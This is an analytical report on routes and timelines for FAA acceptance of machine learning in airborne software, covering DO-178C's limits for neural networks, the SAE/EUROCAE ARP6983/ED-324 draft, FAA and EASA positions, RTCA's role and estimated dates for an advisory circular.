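The FAA also plans to replace AC 20-115D, its circular on airborne software, with AC 20-115E. The June 2026 report lists the new circular for DO-395, a supplement to DO-178C on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. A developer who buys a finished operating system or uses an open-source library may be unable to get the requirements, reviews and test records that DO-178C calls for. DO-395 is meant to set out how such software can be used in an approved system.

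In December 2025 the committee was still resolving comments on the draft, and it asked for advice about software at Levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Brenda Ocker of the FAA said the agency wanted to see the final document, and how industry used it, before deciding about those levels. EASA's representative also said more information was needed. The FAA could therefore accept DO-395 for less critical software first and leave the higher levels to individual projects. As of June 2026, RTCA had not published DO-395, and the FAA had given no date for AC 20-115E.

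## How a machine learning standard could be accepted, 2019 to 2026

The FAA has no machine learning document from RTCA to accept. The leading draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, comes from SAE International and EUROCAE, which had not announced its publication by early December 2026. If they publish it soon and the FAA moves at its usual speed, a circular open to all applicants might arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031. Until then, most companies will have to agree on terms with the FAA for each project.

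### Why a neural network fits DO-178C badly

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from example data instead of from rules an engineer writes. The usual form is a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results, often through many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples.

Imagine a terrain warning unit with a network of just two weights. Its inputs are the rate of descent *d*, in thousands of feet per minute, and the height *h*, in thousands of feet. It sounds the alarm if

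*d* − 2*h* > 0

With weights of 1 and −2, the alarm sounds when the aircraft is less than 30 seconds from the ground at its current rate of descent. If bad training data produced −20 instead of −2, the alarm would sound only 3 seconds before impact, but the code would be identical, because the weights are numbers that it reads in.

The faulty network passes two tests that would together satisfy MC/DC, the strictest coverage rule in DO-178C. The alarm should sound in the first test, where the aircraft is at 100 feet and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and stay silent in the second, where it is at 5,000 feet and descending at 500 feet per minute.

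An engineer could find this fault by working out what −20 means or by testing at 20 seconds from impact. But a real network may have millions of weights, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself, so engineers have no detailed requirement to trace it to. Coverage also no longer shows where tests are missing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

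The main difficulty is predicting what a neural network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Randomness is a lesser problem, because a network with frozen weights can give the same output every time for the same input, as the glossary of The Air Current, a trade publication, notes. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

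### The SAE and EUROCAE draft

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its first task was a report explaining where existing standards fall short, which EUROCAE wanted within six months. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is dated 30 April 2021, though EUROCAE lists its own version under the end of 2020. A taxonomy followed in December 2024. It defines terms but, according to SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), offers no guidance or objectives.

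The standard itself has taken longer. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. But SAE's first ballot had closed that April with about 1,800 comments. By August the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from members and non-members from 1 August to mid-September, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The companion documents on use cases and supporting information have a target of June 2027.

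The first version covers only models trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and these models must not keep learning in service. It also stops at Level C, so an applicant cannot use it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. A second version should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

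The draft adds a stage between the design of the aircraft system and the writing of software. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the warning unit, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers define what the constituent must do and in what conditions, such as which terrain and speeds.
2. They collect examples that cover those conditions, check their quality, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
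3. They design and train the model.
4. They verify the data and the trained model against the requirements.
5. They build the model into the aircraft's software or hardware under DO-178C or its hardware equivalent, DO-254, and check that it still performs as it did after training.

The last step matters because developers train models on powerful computers but run them on much smaller ones. Rounding a model's weights to fit the smaller computer could change when the alarm sounds. Engineers call the whole sequence "W-shaped" because it joins a V for learning to the V they traditionally draw for design and testing.

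DO-178C therefore still applies to the code. The new standard would supply the evidence that DO-178C cannot, mainly about whether the data were good enough and whether the model works on examples it has not seen.

### What the FAA and EASA want

The FAA has reservations about the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks it concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

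- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much confidence each output deserves
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs

This objection is slightly surprising from an agency that has long accepted DO-178, which also relies heavily on process. The difference may be that a reviewer can read ordinary code and judge whether the process worked, but cannot do that with a million weights. The FAA could still recognise the standard and add its own performance requirements, much as it added requirements to DO-178C in AC 20-115D.

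The FAA set out its general policy in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. According to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), the agency's research advisory committee recommended work on the subject in 2022, and the FAA began writing in May 2023. The Air Current reported that the FAA released the 31-page document at a meeting of specialists on 24 July 2024. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and frozen models, keep existing methods where they work, and rely on consensus standards, including those from RTCA, EUROCAE and SAE. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) contrasted the FAA's roadmap, which sets no dates, with EASA's, which has a timeline running to fully autonomous airliners in about 2050.

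There is little sign of formal FAA guidance since then. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policy documents, although draft circulars may appear elsewhere. Research continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

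EASA is writing rules first. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, under rulemaking task RMT.0742, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are in place, EASA's concept paper describes what it expects from applicants, and in June EASA extended the paper to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

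EASA's main concern is that ED-324 may arrive too late to support these rules. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The two regulators agree on where to start, since EASA's initial limits also exclude Levels A and B and allow only supervised learning done before the model enters service.

### RTCA's part

RTCA has mostly held discussions. On 28 November 2023 it held a workshop for nearly 200 people, partly to start drafting terms of reference. At the end, RTCA (2023) said it wanted to avoid duplicating other organisations' work.

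Two years later it held a members-only workshop, which the FAA missed because of the government shutdown. RTCA (2026) reported that members had recommended several topic papers on machine learning. One would probably cover the link between high-level and low-level requirements, where traceability breaks down for a neural network. Such papers may be useful but would have little formal authority. Those from the joint user group described in RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software*, for example, do not represent official policy of RTCA, EUROCAE or any regulator.

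In December 2025 RTCA said it had met with SAE and that both intended their AI work to be complementary. In March 2026 an official told RTCA's Program Management Committee that RTCA had no formal coordination relationship with SAE. She was answering a question about aircraft surveillance but described the relationship in general terms. The FAA's June 2026 status report covers published and unfinished RTCA documents and includes nothing on machine learning.

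### The possible routes

The FAA could accept a machine learning method in at least five ways.

| Route | Who acts | What it needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New circular for ARP6983/ED-324 | SAE and EUROCAE, then the FAA | A published standard and a circular | Any applicant, up to Level C |
| RTCA supplement to DO-178C | RTCA and EUROCAE, then the FAA | A new committee, a finished supplement and a revised AC 20-115 | Any applicant with airborne software |
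| Issue paper | One applicant and the FAA | Agreed evidence for a particular design | Normally that project |
| Part 23 acceptance | A standards body, then the FAA | A suitable standard and an FAA notice | Makers of small aeroplanes |
| Alternative method | One applicant and the FAA | A case that it gives equivalent assurance | Normally that project |

A new advisory circular is the most likely route to general acceptance. SAE's authorship should not be an obstacle, because the FAA already recognised ARP4754A, SAE's standard for developing aircraft systems, in AC 20-174. EUROCAE's involvement makes it easier for EASA to recognise the same text.

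An RTCA supplement on machine learning would fit the structure of DO-178C, which already has three supplements. The software user group can propose one to RTCA, EUROCAE and the regulators, who would then discuss whether to form a committee. But a supplement to DO-178C covers software, and much of the difficulty with machine learning comes earlier, when engineers decide what the system must do and which data represent it. RTCA would also be starting seven years after its competitors, and it has promised to avoid duplication on this subject.

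Issue papers already work, at least for simple systems. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It deliberately chose a Level D function, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed to a means of compliance that applies to several TSOs. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning. It is good evidence for Level D, but much weaker evidence for a system that pilots depend on.

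The FAA's Part 23 rules offer a faster path, but only for small aeroplanes. On 18 November 2026 the FAA accepted ASTM F3264-25, an industry standard, as a means of compliance for 65 sections of Part 23. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA did this through a notice instead of a circular and declined to accept some provisions for all applicants. The standard is a 2025 edition, so acceptance took less than two years. A standards body could presumably submit a machine learning standard in the same way, but airliners and helicopters fall under other rules.

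An applicant could also propose a different kind of argument. The best-developed candidate is Overarching Properties, a research approach that replaces a long list of objectives with three broad claims: the developers correctly understood what the system should do, the system does it, and anything extra in the system causes no unacceptable harm. This approach suits neural networks better than DO-178C does because it doesn't prescribe a coverage measure or traceability to source code. The applicant still needs convincing evidence for each claim, and the third is especially hard to support when nobody can say what each part of a network does.

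*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the approach to a system at Level A, a level that ARP6983 excludes. The paper presents research, not an accepted means of compliance.

### A dated estimate

The estimated date for a general circular depends on when SAE and EUROCAE publish their standard and how long the FAA then takes. Their publication target has slipped twice since mid-2025, by six months each time, so a third slip, to June 2027, is plausible.

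A fairly optimistic assumption is that the FAA would take 19 months to accept a machine learning standard, as it did with DO-178C. The June 2026 status report supports a slower estimate. It has 29 entries that pair a published RTCA document with a dated plan for a circular. The median gap between publication and the planned date is about three years and seven months, and the shortest is just under two years.

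| ARP6983/ED-324 published | Circular after 19 months | Circular after 3 years 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| End of June 2027 | January 2029 | January 2031 |

The middle of this range is late 2029. The slower figure comes from a list of pending decisions, which overrepresents slow ones, but the dates on that list also tend to slip. The FAA could move much faster, as it did with DO-178B. It could also wait for the companion documents or decide that its objections require a revised standard. The table assumes that the FAA does neither, and that it wants to use ARP6983 at all.

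An RTCA supplement would take longer. The committee that wrote DO-178C worked for six years and eight months. If a new committee started in January 2027 and took as long, it would finish in late 2033, and the circular would follow 19 months later, in 2035. A supplement is a smaller job than DO-178C and could build on the SAE work, so 2035 is closer to an upper estimate. There is too little agreement on Levels A and B to give a date for them by any general route.

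### Whether the delay does harm

People in the industry complain that delay keeps useful systems out of aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues list helicopter functions that could find casualties in poor visibility, detect unexpected obstacles and give early warning of mechanical faults. They argue that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a process, companies will have to certify the same system twice, and the cost could make many projects uneconomic. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also stresses the potential safety benefits. These groups have an interest in faster approval, but an FAA advisory subcommittee raised a similar concern. According to the FAA (2023), the subcommittee had asked the agency to publish a phased roadmap for guidance because industry needed one. The roadmap that followed had no dates,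 so it only partly met that request.

The argument for waiting is that a regulator can't write good general rules for a technology it has barely certified. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes one expert who says the FAA wants industry to "help teach the regulator through incremental certification". Because the FAA revises circulars slowly, a premature one could fix the wrong tests in place for years. The SAE and EUROCAE committee reasoned similarly when it stopped at Level C, which limits the damage if its methods prove inadequate.

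But waiting is useful only if evidence builds up while the FAA waits. The FAA learned something about Level D advisory tools from the Collins project, but ten more projects like it would not show how to approve a runway alignment system. Other companies also need to learn from each agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that regulators publish more detailed issue papers for common uses, so that applicants know what to expect. This would reduce some of the harm from delay without committing the FAA to a general standard. It would probably help small companies most, since they can least afford to negotiate every point from scratch.
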